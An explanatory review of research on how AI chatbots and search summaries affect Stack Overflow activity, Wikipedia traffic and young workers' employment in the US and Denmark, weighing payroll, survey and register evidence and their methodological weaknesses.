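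AI-written posts might also have replaced missing human ones. Ibrahim and Zaki ran 274,411 posts through software that estimates how machine-like a text is, and compared the change in average scores between groups so that constant errors in the software would cancel out. The share of AI-written posts rose by only 2 to 3 percentage points more in the advice communities. It would have taken a difference of 5.1 points to hide even the smallest fall that earlier studies reported for Reddit.

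None of this rules out ChatGPT as a cause of Stack Overflow's decline. Ibrahim and Zaki measured drift on Reddit, and a drift of 18 percent a year could not take a site from 108,563 questions to 1,304 in under four years. Chatbots are also unusually well suited to programming. Ibrahim and Zaki's work does weaken the estimates from the first few months, when the supposed effects were small enough for drift to have caused them.

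The kind of question has changed too. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) sorted Stack Overflow's questions by difficulty. Basic questions fell from 33 percent of the total before ChatGPT to 6.7 percent three years later, and intermediate ones fell from 53 to 35 percent, so the advanced share rose from about 13 to 58 percent. The total had dropped by more than three-quarters within two years and kept falling, so the number of advanced questions probably didn't rise, but programmers had mostly stopped asking easy ones in public. Moderators who drive away beginners would have the same effect, but they had been doing so since 2014, well before ChatGPT.

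The number of new questions on Stack Overflow measures how much new material programmers publicly add to the site, and that has nearly stopped. It does not measure how many people read the 24 million old questions or get their contents from a chatbot. Stack Overflow's head of community, quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), argues that people have changed how they get knowledge and that the knowledge itself has not disappeared.

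### Search visits to Wikipedia

Wikipedia's traffic records allow a cleaner comparison. Its parent organisation, Wikimedia, publishes monthly counts of human visits to each article from search engines, and many articles exist in several languages. Google made AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, standard in the United States in May 2024, but only began doing so in the European Union in 2025. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compares articles in English with the same articles in German and French.

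The table shows average monthly search visits per article for 499,927 English and German pairs.

| | December 2023 – April 2024 | May – December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4,222 | 3,559 | −15.7% |
| German | 624 | 557 | −10.8% |

If visits to the English articles had fallen only as much as visits to the German ones, 89.2 percent would have remained. The actual figure was 84.3 percent, a loss of about 5.5 percent relative to the German trend (0.843 ÷ 0.892 = 0.945). The comparison with French gives a loss of 4.8 percent. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate the total loss at about 100 million visits a month.

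Only about 40 percent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If American readers account for the whole loss, their search visits fell by around 14 percent, and by more on searches where Google showed a summary. However, the months before and after fall in different seasons. English and German visits moved together from December to April, but they may not normally do so over the summer. Ibrahim and Zaki avoided this problem by matching calendar months, but the records used here begin too late to do the same.

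Other evidence suggests that AI Overviews take clicks from websites. In a two-week field experiment with about 1,000 people, cited by Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, the summaries substantially reduced clicks on ordinary results, by more than the Wikipedia figures imply. Reddit, however, seems to have gained. Another team found that comments rose by 12 percent in communities whose pages Google indexes, perhaps because the summaries often link to Reddit.

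The 5 percent also excludes some of the visits Wikipedia has lost to AI. German and French readers use chatbots too, and when they ask one instead of searching, visits to their editions fall. The subtraction removes that loss from the estimate. Lyu and colleagues looked for the effect of chatbots by comparing articles with each other. After ChatGPT came out, popular recent articles that resembled its answers lost more readers than those that didn't, and there was weaker evidence that people edited them less.

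## Payroll and employment records sorted by exposure to AI

Payroll records don't show whom AI has affected. They list each worker's age, job title and pay, but not the jobs an employer decided not to offer. Researchers therefore rank occupations by AI exposure score and check whether employment has grown more slowly in the highly exposed ones.

### Ranking occupations instead of workers

Mathematicians, court reporters and proofreaders have some of the highest exposure scores, according to *AI and Labor Market Trends* (Chandar, 2026). The best-known study to use such scores is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). Their main score is based on GPT-4's ratings of how far language models could automate each task in O\*NET. Unlike a score built from chat logs, it doesn't depend on who a chatbot's customers are, but it measures what AI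 could do in an occupation, not what employers use it for. The researchers divided occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed.

The payroll records come from ADP, which handles pay for over 26 million workers at American firms. The researchers kept only firms that appear in the records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which gave them between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. This restriction keeps a company's move to ADP from being counted as new hiring, but it also leaves out firms that opened or closed during those years. About 30 percent of the records had no job title, so where possible the researchers used the same worker's title from another month.

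Few other sources are as large and current as ADP's payroll records. When the researchers repeated their analysis with the Current Population Survey, the results were very noisy because the survey had so few young people in each group of occupations. But ADP removes firms' names, so researchers can't add information about which firms use AI, as others have done with Danish records.

### How 13 percent became 19 percent

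Employment rose by about 6 percent across the ADP sample and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that AI has not displaced workers on a wide scale. They say the Budget Lab at Yale University, which tracks AI's effect on the labour market, reached the same conclusion in a 2025 report.

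The picture is different for workers aged 22 to 25. In the two most exposed groups of occupations, their employment fell by about 11 percent. In the other three, it grew by about 10 percent. For every 100 young workers in exposed jobs in November 2022, there would have been 110 in June 2026 if those jobs had kept pace with the rest. There were actually 89:

89 ÷ 110 ≈ 0.81

Employment was 19 percent below the counterfactual. Nearly half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so 19 percent is not the share of jobs that disappeared. Older workers had no comparable gap between more and less exposed jobs.

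The first version of the study, in August 2025, reported a 13 percent decline, and a later one reported 16 percent. The 13, 16 and 19 percent figures don't form a single series because the researchers changed their method. On the current measure, the gap was already 15 percent in July 2025, so it grew by 4 points in 11 months.

The earlier figures came from comparing more and less exposed jobs at the same firm in the same month. If struggling companies that employ many young people in exposed jobs stop hiring altogether, exposed employment will fall for reasons unrelated to AI. The comparison removes this problem because a freeze on all hiring affects both groups of jobs.

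These estimates proved fragile. The researchers later improved how they matched job titles to exposure scores and filled in missing titles. They then applied their original rules for choosing firms to the new data, which also covered 11 more months. The table shows the estimated change in young workers' employment relative to the least exposed occupations.

| | August 2025 version | August 2026 version |
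|---|---|---|
| Most exposed fifth | −11% | −5% |
| Second most exposed fifth | −10% | −12% |

The new estimate for the most exposed fifth is not statistically significant. Looser rules that admit more firms give estimates of about −7 and −11 percent, both significant.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they now emphasise the simple comparison because it requires no modelling choices. It is easier to understand, but it also includes the firm-wide hiring changes that the earlier figure was meant to exclude. In their summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), they acknowledge that the sensitivity of the within-firm estimates raises legitimate questions about how much of the pattern AI caused.

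### The monthly dashboard

Stanford and ADP publish monthly figures in the Canaries Dashboard, launched as part of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026). ADP's chief economist, Richardson, reported in *Canaries Dashboard* that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed jobs was 3 percent lower in July 2026 than a year earlier, while their employment in the least exposed jobs was flat. In the previous update, Richardson had reported a 4.3 percent fall in highly exposed jobs for June.

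July was the 34th month in a row in which employment was lower than a year earlier, though it could have risen between some of those months. A smaller annual fall doesn't necessarily mean a recovery, because it also depends on how bad the previous year was. The dashboard follows firms with five years of records and moves that window forward each month, so the June and July figures don't cover exactly the same firms.

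The Stanford Digital Economy Lab also publishes separate figures for men and women. Over the past year, young women's employment fell by 5.4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 3.6 percent in the least exposed fifth. Young men's employment fell by 3.1 percent in the most exposed fifth and grew by 1.1 percent in the least exposed. The gap between the most and least exposed fifths was more than twice as large for men, although young women are more likely to work in exposed occupations.

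### Fewer hires, not more dismissals

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payroll records to count a hire whenever a worker appeared at a firm where they had not been the month before, and a separation whenever a worker disappeared from one. Young workers' separation rates have dropped since 2022, and the drop was no smaller in highly exposed jobs than in jobs with little exposure. The two kinds of job diverged in their hiring rates instead, whereas separations should have risen if firms were replacing young staff with AI.

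Employment can shrink without anyone losing a job if firms hire fewer replacements. Imagine 1,000 programmers under 26, of whom 300 leave each year to change employers, go back to university or turn 26. If firms hire 300 replacements, employment stays the same. If they hire 200, it falls by 10 percent, even though all 300 would have left anyway.

The researchers also found little difference in base pay between more and less exposed jobs. Base pay excludes bonuses, commissions and shares, which are largest in some of the most exposed occupations, so employers may have cut pay in ways these records don't show. Wages can also adjust slowly.

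A drop in hiring could hurt young people in exposed jobs most even if AI didn't cause it. These jobs often require a degree, so more of the people in them start work at 22 or later, and new workers' employment depends heavily on how much firms are hiring that year. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation by looking at occupations that don't require a degree and at workers aged 18 to 21, and found a similar gap between more and less exposed jobs in both.

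Some of the evidence points more directly to AI. The researchers used Claude's chat logs to separate occupations where people mostly delegate tasks to AI (automation) from those where they mostly work with it. Employment of young workers grew about 10 percentage points less in occupations that scored one standard deviation higher on automation. The effect shrank with age, and working with AI was linked to slightly faster employment growth for people over 40. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can replace knowledge found in textbooks and manuals, which is much of what new graduates offer, more easily than knowledge gained through practice. The age pattern fits this explanation. But the automation measure depends on how occupations were classified from the chat logs, so it includes any errors in that classification.

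### What else separates exposed jobs from the rest

Higher interest rates, rather than AI, may have hurt exposed jobs. Rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations remained about 18 percentage points. But their measure of sensitivity may not suit office jobs, because it comes mostly from how rate changes before 2020 affected industries that produce goods.

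Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation makes much more difference, shrinking the 18-point gap to 9 points. In a sample of firms observed since 2021 instead of 2018, the same adjustment shrank the gap from 19 points to 6, which was no longer statistically significant.

If something other than AI affected graduates, such as lost learning during the pandemic, the smaller estimate, which adjusts for education, is the better measure of AI's effect. But if AI mainly replaces what people learn at university, adjusting for education removes part of that effect. The payroll data can't distinguish between these explanations because education and exposure overlap so closely. None of the least exposed occupations has more than 35 percent graduates, so there is no group of low-exposure graduate jobs to compare with the highly exposed ones.

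Comparing graduates with other graduates avoids part of this problem. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, compares them by what they studied. For new graduates from the most AI-exposed subjects, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent. The fall in earnings is consistent with the stable base pay in ADP's records, because some of these graduates went into lower-paying industries. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop earns less, even if neither programmers nor shop workers have had a pay cut.

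The timing is also a problem for the AI explanation. Relative to the least exposed jobs, employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs grew by about 13 points during the pandemic, then fell by about 30 points from its mid-2020 peak. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the pandemic rise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that this reversal was complete by November 2022 and that the fall continued for more than three years afterwards. A return to normal would have stopped at the pre-pandemic level, but the continued fall doesn't show that the later decline had a different cause from the earlier one.

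Economists disagree about when the decline began. David Deming, who worked on the survey by Bick and colleagues, says in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that, with the fullest set of controls, the decline in exposed occupations becomes statistically significant only in 2024. It says something other than AI probably caused the earlier falls.

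Deming suspects that remote work caused the gap, because it makes beginners harder to train. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for remote work, the gap shrank only from 18 to 15 points. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work explained much of the apparent effect of AI on young people's share of new hires. Brynjolfsson and colleagues then ran the same regression on ADP's payrolls and found that the AI effect grew once they included remote work, while the remote work effect mostly disappeared.

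Either one of the two records is misleading or they describe different groups of workers. Lambert and Schindler sorted people by job seniority, while the Stanford researchers sorted them by age, so the same regression may have measured different things. Online profiles also rely on people's own descriptions of their careers, and some people never create a profile. ADP's records avoid that problem but leave out anyone who works for a firm outside the sample.

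### Payrolls against national records

Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked their results against the American Community Survey, a government survey much larger than the Current Population Survey. The table shows the growth in employment of young workers between 2022 and 2024 in the most exposed fifth of occupations minus that in the least exposed fifth, in percentage points.

| | ADP | National survey |
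|---|---|---|
| All sectors | −13 | −2 |
| Professional, information and finance | −23 | −21 |
| Goods-producing | −4 | +6 |
| Trade, transport and utilities | −11 | −5 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7 | +25 |
| Leisure and other services | −8 | −2 |

The overall national gap is so small that it could be zero. The two sources match closely for professional, information and financial firms, which employ 34 percent of ADP's young workers and 22 percent of those in the national survey. They differ most for schools, hospitals and government, which are under-represented in ADP's sample.

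This suggests that the decline in white-collar industries is real but that ADP's overall figure exaggerates it for the country. Young people who could not find work at a bank or software company may have gone to a hospital or a school, where ADP is less likely to record them. Part of the difference may also come from the survey, because the Census Bureau revised the weights it uses to scale up the 2024 answers. Without weights, the national gap is about −5 points instead of −2.

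Records that employers send to the government cover a broader range of firms. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, used them to study workers aged 22 to 24 and found a similar pattern. In the fifth of industry-state combinations most exposed to AI, employment in this age group fell by 12 percent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT came out, mainly because firms hired fewer people. It stayed stable in less exposed industries.

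By early 2025 the hiring rate had largely recovered, but only because the workforce had shrunk. If a workforce falls from 1,000 to 880 and annual hires fall from 300 to 264, the hiring rate stays at 30 percent even though firms are hiring 12 percent fewer people.

Tucker's scores apply to industries instead of occupations, so a programmer and a receptionist at the same software company count as equally exposed. This is less precise, but the result doesn't depend on ADP's job titles or its choice of clients. Because two such different records show a similar decline, the decline is less likely to come from an error in either one.

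The two studies share some weaknesses. Tucker also found that trends had shifted around the start of the pandemic, and estimated that interest rates could explain up to a quarter of the relative fall in young employment. Hiring fell immediately after ChatGPT's release, which is surprisingly fast for a technology that few firms had adopted. Employers may have cut hiring in anticipation, but another cause that coincided with the release would produce the same pattern.

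### Graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026

If young people are finding it harder to get their first job, unemployment among new graduates might rise. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for such a rise in Current Population Survey data on people aged 22 to 25 whose highest qualification is a bachelor's degree and who are no longer studying. This group's unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, so Fairlie and Wu compared the summer of 2026 with the previous four summers.

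Fairlie and Wu found no spike in unemployment among young graduates, and no significant rise compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. The official rate counts only people who have looked for work in the past four weeks, so they also counted those who wanted a job but were not looking. This added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but they still found no significant increase in 2026. They did find some evidence that unemployment was higher in occupations where people can work remotely.

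The result and the payroll studies could both be right, although they seem to contradict each other. For example, among 1,000 hypothetical graduates, 55 who would have gone into exposed jobs might find other work instead.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed jobs | 500 | 445 |
| Other jobs | 420 | 475 |
| Unemployed | 80 | 80 |

The unemployment rate is 8 percent in both columns, but employment is 11 percent lower in exposed jobs and 13 percent higher in other jobs, so a comparison like the one in the Canaries study would show a gap of about 21 percent. The 55 people who moved count twice in that gap because they reduce employment in the exposed group and increase it in the comparison group. In ADP's records, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 1.9 percent, so some of the 19 percent gap may have arisen this way.

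People can also disappear from unemployment figures without finding work. The Dallas Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, found lower employment among young workers in exposed occupations in the Current Population Survey too. The San Francisco Fed's *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* attributes this mainly to fewer people moving directly from outside the workforce into a job. Layoffs played little part, and unemployed people were not finding jobs much more slowly. Someone who stays at university for a master's degree because there are no jobs would add to this decline, but Fairlie and Wu exclude students.

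Sample size also matters. If a survey reached 1,000 recent graduates in each of two summers and 7 percent were unemployed in the first, the rate would have to reach about 9.4 percent in the second for the difference to be statistically significant. Fairlie and Wu had more data than this because they used several months and years, but surveys can still easily miss a modest effect. If a fifth of graduates studied the most exposed subjects, the 5-point fall in their employment that the Census Bureau's paper found would lower employment among all graduates by only one point.

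Fairlie and Wu's choice of comparison years may also hide an effect. They expected 2026 to be the first year in which AI was widespread enough to affect graduates noticeably. But if the gap has been widening since ChatGPT's release, as the Canaries study found, three of their four comparison summers already include some of AI's effect. Their test is better suited to detecting a sudden change in 2026 than a slow decline.

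Given these explanations, stable unemployment is good evidence against mass joblessness among graduates, but weak evidence about whether firms are hiring fewer of them for jobs exposed to AI. None of the explanations shows that the payroll studies are right about AI.

Unemployment is rising in the occupations most exposed to AI, but no faster than in the least exposed ones, according to SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford. These figures leave out unemployed graduates who have never worked, because government statistics classify unemployed people by their last job.

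The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* argues that AI is unlikely to be behind the weak job market, because unemployment has risen over the past three years among young people both with and without degrees. But AI could raise unemployment in both groups, because a graduate who cannot find an office job may take a café job that would otherwise have gone to someone without a degree. The difference between the groups would then understate AI's effect. Fairlie and Wu use the same comparison group, so this could affect their results too.

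### People who were never hired

Researchers could also ask people whether they have lost a job because of AI, as Jeffrey Dixon, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross, did through a YouGov poll of 1,250 employed Americans in the summer of 2026. *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that about 3 percent said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023, and a similar share were not sure. About 9 percent said they had received a promotion or other advancement related to AI.

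Three percent of 1,250 is about 38 people. Random sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 2 to 4 percent, and careless answers add to the uncertainty. If 4 percent of respondents chose at random among "yes", "no" and "not sure", they would give about 17 of the 38 "yes" answers. The poll also left out everyone who was out of work, including anyone who had lost a job to AI and not found another.

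Even careful respondents may not know why they lost their jobs. They usually have only their employer's explanation, and an employer may prefer to blame AI or to avoid mentioning it. In a Gallup survey in February 2026, 1 percent of laid-off workers named AI or automation as the main reason. In a survey by the company ResumeGenius, 53 percent of laid-off workers thought that AI or automation had contributed, but only 22 percent said their employer had confirmed it. The questions and samples differ, but the gaps between these figures suggest that results depend heavily on whether a survey asks what people were told or what they suspect.

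The question about losing a job also cannot measure a fall in hiring. If a firm that used to recruit ten junior programmers a year now recruits six, the four who would have got the other jobs never worked there, so they can truthfully answer that they have not lost a job to AI. They probably don't know that the jobs would have existed. A low figure in Dixon's poll is therefore compatible with a large fall in hiring, and it fits the payroll evidence that firms have not been dismissing more young workers.

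A better survey question would ask people without work whether they want a job, as Fairlie and Wu's expanded measure does, because they can answer that without knowing why they are out of work. Payroll records can show that firms hired fewer people than expected, but not who missed out or what they did instead. To follow those people, researchers would need to link education records to later earnings and include graduates who never appear on a payroll.

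## Employment records of firms and workers known to use AI

An exposure score gives the same value to every accountant, whether or not their firm has bought an AI tool. Researchers can avoid this by finding out which firms or workers use AI and following them in employment records. This is easiest in Denmark, where the tax authorities collect every employee's pay, hours, occupation and employer each month. The national statistics office, Statistics Denmark, can link these records to survey answers using coded personal numbers.

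The tax records contain nothing about AI, so the two main Danish studies use a survey to identify who uses AI and a behavioural trace to see what happened to their jobs. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), a review of research on firms' use of AI, lists a Canadian study that also links a technology survey to administrative records.

### Firms that started in 2023

In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, a working paper from Denmark's central bank, Danmarks Nationalbank, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) identified AI adopters from Statistics Denmark's survey of firms' technology use. The EU's statistics office dropped its AI questions in 2022, but Denmark kept asking them, so a firm that reported no AI in 2022 and some in 2023 must have started in between. Other European countries lack the 2022 answers, so researchers there can't date adoption in the same way.

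The researchers wanted early adopters because employment changes slowly. They also needed firms without AI for comparison, and those are becoming scarcer. The share of surveyed firms using AI rose from 15 percent in 2023 to 43 percent in 2025, and Danmarks Nationalbank's *AI og arbejdsmarkedet* (2026) reports that it is now 59 percent.

Adopters were larger than other firms and had more staff in exposed occupations. Bonin and colleagues therefore first compared each firm with its own past. They fitted a trend to its employment in 2021 and 2022, extended it forward, and measured how far later employment departed from it. Suppose a firm had 50 staff at the end of 2022 and had been growing by 4 percent a year. On that trend it would have about 54 staff two years later, so if it still has 50, it is about 7.5 percent below trend. If similar firms without AI are 1.5 percent below theirs, the difference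 is 6 percentage points.

The researchers found about that gap two years after adoption, and it had reached 11 percent by late 2025. These figures are shortfalls against a counterfactual. In an earlier version of the study, *Prompting Change* (2026), employment grew among both adopters and non-adopters.

The whole gap came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent staff. By late 2025 their employment was about 15 percent below trend because they hired fewer people, not because they dismissed more. Larger adopters' total headcount stayed on trend, though they moved towards occupations less exposed to AI. Across all adopters, the number of staff with under two years at the firm fell about 24 percent below trend. Employment in exposed occupations was 25 percent below trend, against 7 percent in other occupations.

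Wages at adopting firms did not change relative to wages at non-adopting firms. According to the earlier version, the design partly explains this, because firms in one industry compete for the same workers. If AI lowered the market wage for copywriters, adopters and non-adopters would both pay less, and comparing them would not reveal the fall.

The shortfall is too small to see in Denmark's total employment. If, hypothetically, small adopters employed 4 percent of all workers, a 15 percent shortfall would lower national employment by only 0.6 percent, even if none of the affected workers found another job. Signe Krogstrup, one of the bank's governors, thinks they found other jobs, according to Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026). Those who went to firms without AI would inflate the 11 percent figure, just as people moving to less exposed jobs may inflate the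 Canaries gap.

### Workers who use chatbots

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed workers instead of firms. They chose 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists, software developers and teachers, and drew random workplaces within each. Statistics Denmark invited 115,000 people through the digital mailbox that every Dane has, in late 2023 and again in late 2024. About 25,000 people (22 percent) answered each time.

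People who answer such a survey may differ from those who ignore it. The researchers randomly varied the reward for taking part, which brings in some people who would otherwise not respond. They found that their results did not depend on how willing people were to respond. They also checked answers against the registers.

They then compared chatbot users with non-users in the same occupation, before and after ChatGPT's release. In late 2024, users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9 percent more than similar people who neither used chatbots nor had been encouraged to. For users without encouragement, the difference was 4 percent. But in the registers, these users had already earned more before ChatGPT existed. Their pay had not grown faster since, and the estimates rule out an average effect on earnings of more than 2 percent in either direction.

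Humlum and Vestergaard also compared workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with those that didn't. Total hours had not diverged, and the estimates again exclude a difference above 2 percent. Young people's employment had fallen in several exposed occupations in Denmark, much as in the Canaries study, but their share of jobs had not fallen more at the encouraging workplaces. The estimates rule out a drop of more than a third of a percentage point there. Since 43 percent of workplaces encouraged chatbots, adoption could explain a national drop of at most

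0.43 × 0.33 ≈ 0.14 percentage points

The actual drop was about 0.6 points. Humlum and Vestergaard call the possible contribution of 0.14 points a small fraction of that, though it is nearly a quarter.

The first version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), ruled out effects on earnings above 1 percent with data up to June 2024. The 2026 version adds six months of data but rules out only effects above 2 percent. Neither limit applies to single occupations, where estimates are much noisier and the first version could generally rule out only changes above 6 percent.

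The newer version found one change in the registers. By December 2024, chatbot users had increased their hours in their current occupation by about 4 percent of a full-time job relative to non-users, because more of them had recently switched into it. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes, but too few people switched to move the average. Chatbots may have helped them get into new occupations, or people learning a new job may find chatbots more useful. The survey did not record when each person began using chatbots, so the data can't show whether the chatbot use or the switch came first.

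### Firms that adopt early are different

Neither study assigned AI to anyone at random. Bonin and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the shortfall, because a firm's use of AI and its hiring probably both follow from a wider strategy. An owner who wants to cut costs may freeze recruitment and buy AI tools at the same time.

Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues (2026), in *Who Adopts AI?*, linked other Danish firm surveys to registers and found that larger firms and firms with better digital infrastructure were more likely to adopt AI. The kind of staff a firm had also mattered, in ways that varied by technology, so which firms count as adopters depends on how a survey defines AI.

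Humlum and Vestergaard found much less of a pattern in which employers encourage chatbot use. Firm characteristics such as age, size and productivity explained only 1.3 percent of the variation in encouragement within occupations. Similar firms had often made opposite choices, which makes comparisons between them more credible. But these firms could still differ in ways a register doesn't record, such as an owner's plans or a manager's ambitions.

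Researchers can also reweight the comparison group. In the June 2026 version of the Nationalbank study, the shortfall after two years was about 8 percent. It grew to about 14 percent when the researchers gave more weight to non-adopters that resembled adopters in size, wage bill, hours and average pay before 2023. Differences in these characteristics therefore don't explain the shortfall, but its estimated size depends a good deal on the choice of comparison firms.

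Comparing firms with their own past creates another difficulty if adopters had been growing unusually fast. The years 2021 and 2022 included the recovery from the pandemic, and few firms keep up a burst of growth. In this invented case, AI has no effect at all:

| | Yearly growth, 2021–22 | Yearly growth, 2023–24 | Staff at end of 2024 (2022 = 100) | Staff if the old trend had continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
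| Adopters | 5% | 2% | 104 | 110 |
| Non-adopters | 2% | 2% | 104 | 104 |

The adopters end up nearly 6 percent below their previous trend, while the non-adopters end up exactly on theirs. A trend that was too steep would also produce the steadily widening gap that Bonin and colleagues found. Both groups stayed close to their trends before 2023, but this is only weakly reassuring because the researchers had fitted the trends to those same years.

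A return to normal growth is a weaker explanation for some of their other results. It would probably lead a firm to recruit fewer people of every kind, but the adopters' shortfall was more than three times as large in exposed occupations, and large adopters had no shortfall.

### Where the two Danish results conflict

The difference in dates explains part of the disagreement. Humlum and Vestergaard's records stop in December 2024, and the gap that the Nationalbank found nearly doubled after that. But the gap had already reached 6 percent around that time, well above the 2 percent that Humlum and Vestergaard rule out.

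Adopters in the two studies had also used AI for different lengths of time. The Nationalbank followed firms that started in 2023, while Humlum and Vestergaard's main comparison uses workplaces that encouraged chatbots in late 2024, some of which had only just begun. If a third of these workplaces had started in 2023 and fallen 6 percent behind, and the rest had not yet changed, the average gap would be 2 percent, which is at the limit of what the study could detect.

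The two groups may also use AI in different ways. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), which uses US Census Bureau data, found that firms that had built AI into their business functions and invested in it tended to lose employment. Workers' own use of AI for tasks had no such association after accounting for the firm's deployment. A Danish firm that reports using AI may have put it into its operations, while staff at a workplace that encourages chatbots may just be writing emails faster. Both results could then hold. Two findings count against this explanation. Humlum and Vestergaard found no change in employment even where employers combined encouragement with a company chatbot and training, and most of the growth in AI use in the Nationalbank's survey came from generating text and code.

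The studies also use different counterfactuals. In the table above, comparing the two groups' growth since 2022 shows no difference, while comparing each group with its earlier trend shows a gap of 6 percent. Humlum and Vestergaard's month-by-month estimates come from the first kind of comparison. Both calculations describe the records correctly and differ only in whether they assume the adopters' earlier growth would have lasted. It would help to know how much faster the adopters in the Nationalbank's study were growing than other firms before 2023, and whether the shortfall remains when researchers compare them only with firms that had grown as fast.

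The findings conflict most on young workers. Bonin and colleagues found that employment at firms that adopted AI fell most among young, university-educated staff, while Humlum and Vestergaard found no sign that workplaces that encouraged AI use had reduced young people's share of jobs. Differences in timing could explain this too, but nobody has yet used both study designs on the same firms.

The studies agree that adopters explain only a minority of the wider decline. Bonin and colleagues attributed about a quarter of the fall in employment in AI-exposed industries to adoption. The rest arose because these industries contained more firms that were shrinking whether or not they used AI. Studies that use exposure scores would count the whole decline and so could overstate AI's effect. Adoption studies could understate it. If firms without AI stopped hiring because they expected to need fewer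 people soon, comparing them with adopters would not detect the jobs lost to AI.

European evidence is inconclusive. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, matched European firms with comparable American ones to separate AI's effect from firms' reasons for adopting it. They estimated that AI raised output per worker by 4 percent without reducing employment. The gains were concentrated in medium and large firms, whereas the Danish hiring shortfall was in small ones.

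### When the survey answer is wrong

However complete the payroll register is, a wrong answer to the AI question puts a firm in the wrong group. Random errors shrink the estimate, as they do in surveys that link AI use to depression:

observed gap = true gap × (share of reported adopters that use AI − share of reported non-adopters that use AI)

If 150 of 1,000 firms use AI and a tenth of each group answers wrongly, 135 users and 85 non-users will say yes, so only 61 percent of the reported adopters actually use it. Among the 780 firms that say no, 15 use AI, or 2 percent. Comparing the two reported groups would show 59 percent of the true gap between users and non-users, so a true shortfall of 11 percent would look like 6.5 percent. Most of this underestimate comes from non-users who say yes, because non-users greatly outnumber users.

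Errors on that scale seem unlikely in the Nationalbank's data, because Bonin and colleagues found that firms' answers were highly persistent. If errors were random each year, only about 59 percent of the firms that said yes in one survey would say yes in the next, leaving aside new adopters. This check would miss a firm that misunderstands the question the same way every year.

If managers who had frozen hiring were more likely to describe ordinary software as AI, the reporting errors would not be random, and adopters would appear to hire less even if AI had no effect on hiring. About half of the Danish adopters said that AI had not yet been profitable, so they probably didn't claim to use it just to boast, but some may have wrongly reported using it for other reasons.

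A firm's truthful answer about whether it has adopted AI can also mislead about whether its workers use it. Bonney and colleagues found that American workers may use AI in firms that haven't adopted it, and that firms may adopt it without their workers using it. In Humlum and Vestergaard's survey, 41 percent of workers had used chatbots at work where employers neither encouraged it nor offered a tool or training, compared with 76 percent where employers encouraged use but did nothing else. The gap is only 35 percentage points. If the effect on employment grew in proportion to the share of workers who had used a chatbot, ruling out a difference of more than 2 percent between the two kinds of workplace would still allow an effect of almost 6 percent (2 ÷ 0.35) when a workplace went from no use to universal use.

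The Nationalbank's estimate is diluted in the same way, since staff at its non-adopting firms presumably use ChatGPT too. Both estimates are therefore poor guides to the total effect of AI, but the dilution doesn't explain why one study found a shortfall and the other didn't.

Because several people from the same workplace answered their survey, Humlum and Vestergaard could check coworkers' answers against each other, which a survey of firms doesn't allow. Coworkers mostly agreed about their employer's policy, and the results held when the researchers classified each person's workplace by what colleagues had reported. One worker's mistake or mood therefore can't account for the findings, though a whole office may misunderstand a policy that management never explained.

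Researchers can use AI companies' own records instead of asking firms whether they use AI. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) dates adoption by American public companies from their first use of OpenAI's business product. This avoids survey errors caused by memory and question wording, but it doesn't remove selection, since a company with twice as many employees was about 1.4 percentage points more likely to adopt in a given year. It would also misclassify a company that bought its AI from Anthropic or Google as a non-adopter.

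## Word counts and the share of writing done with AI

A company's press releases may show that it uses AI even if nobody there has answered a survey. Chatbots overuse certain words, such as "delve", "underscore" and "intricate", which became much more common in published writing after ChatGPT came out. Counting these marker words across thousands of texts can show roughly how many were written with help from AI. A single "underscore" doesn't prove that the writer used AI, because people used the word before 2022 and some have since picked it up from chatbots.

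### Why researchers don't judge single documents

Running every text through a detector, software that labels a document as human or AI writing, and counting the labels can give a misleading estimate of how much writing is done with AI. Liang (2026), in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, tested seven popular detectors on human-written essays. The detectors were nearly perfect on essays by American eighth-graders, but they labelled more than half of the essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, as AI writing. Detectors often treat predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language tend to use a smaller range of words. When Liang had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the detectors flagged fewer of them, even though the essays now contained AI writing.

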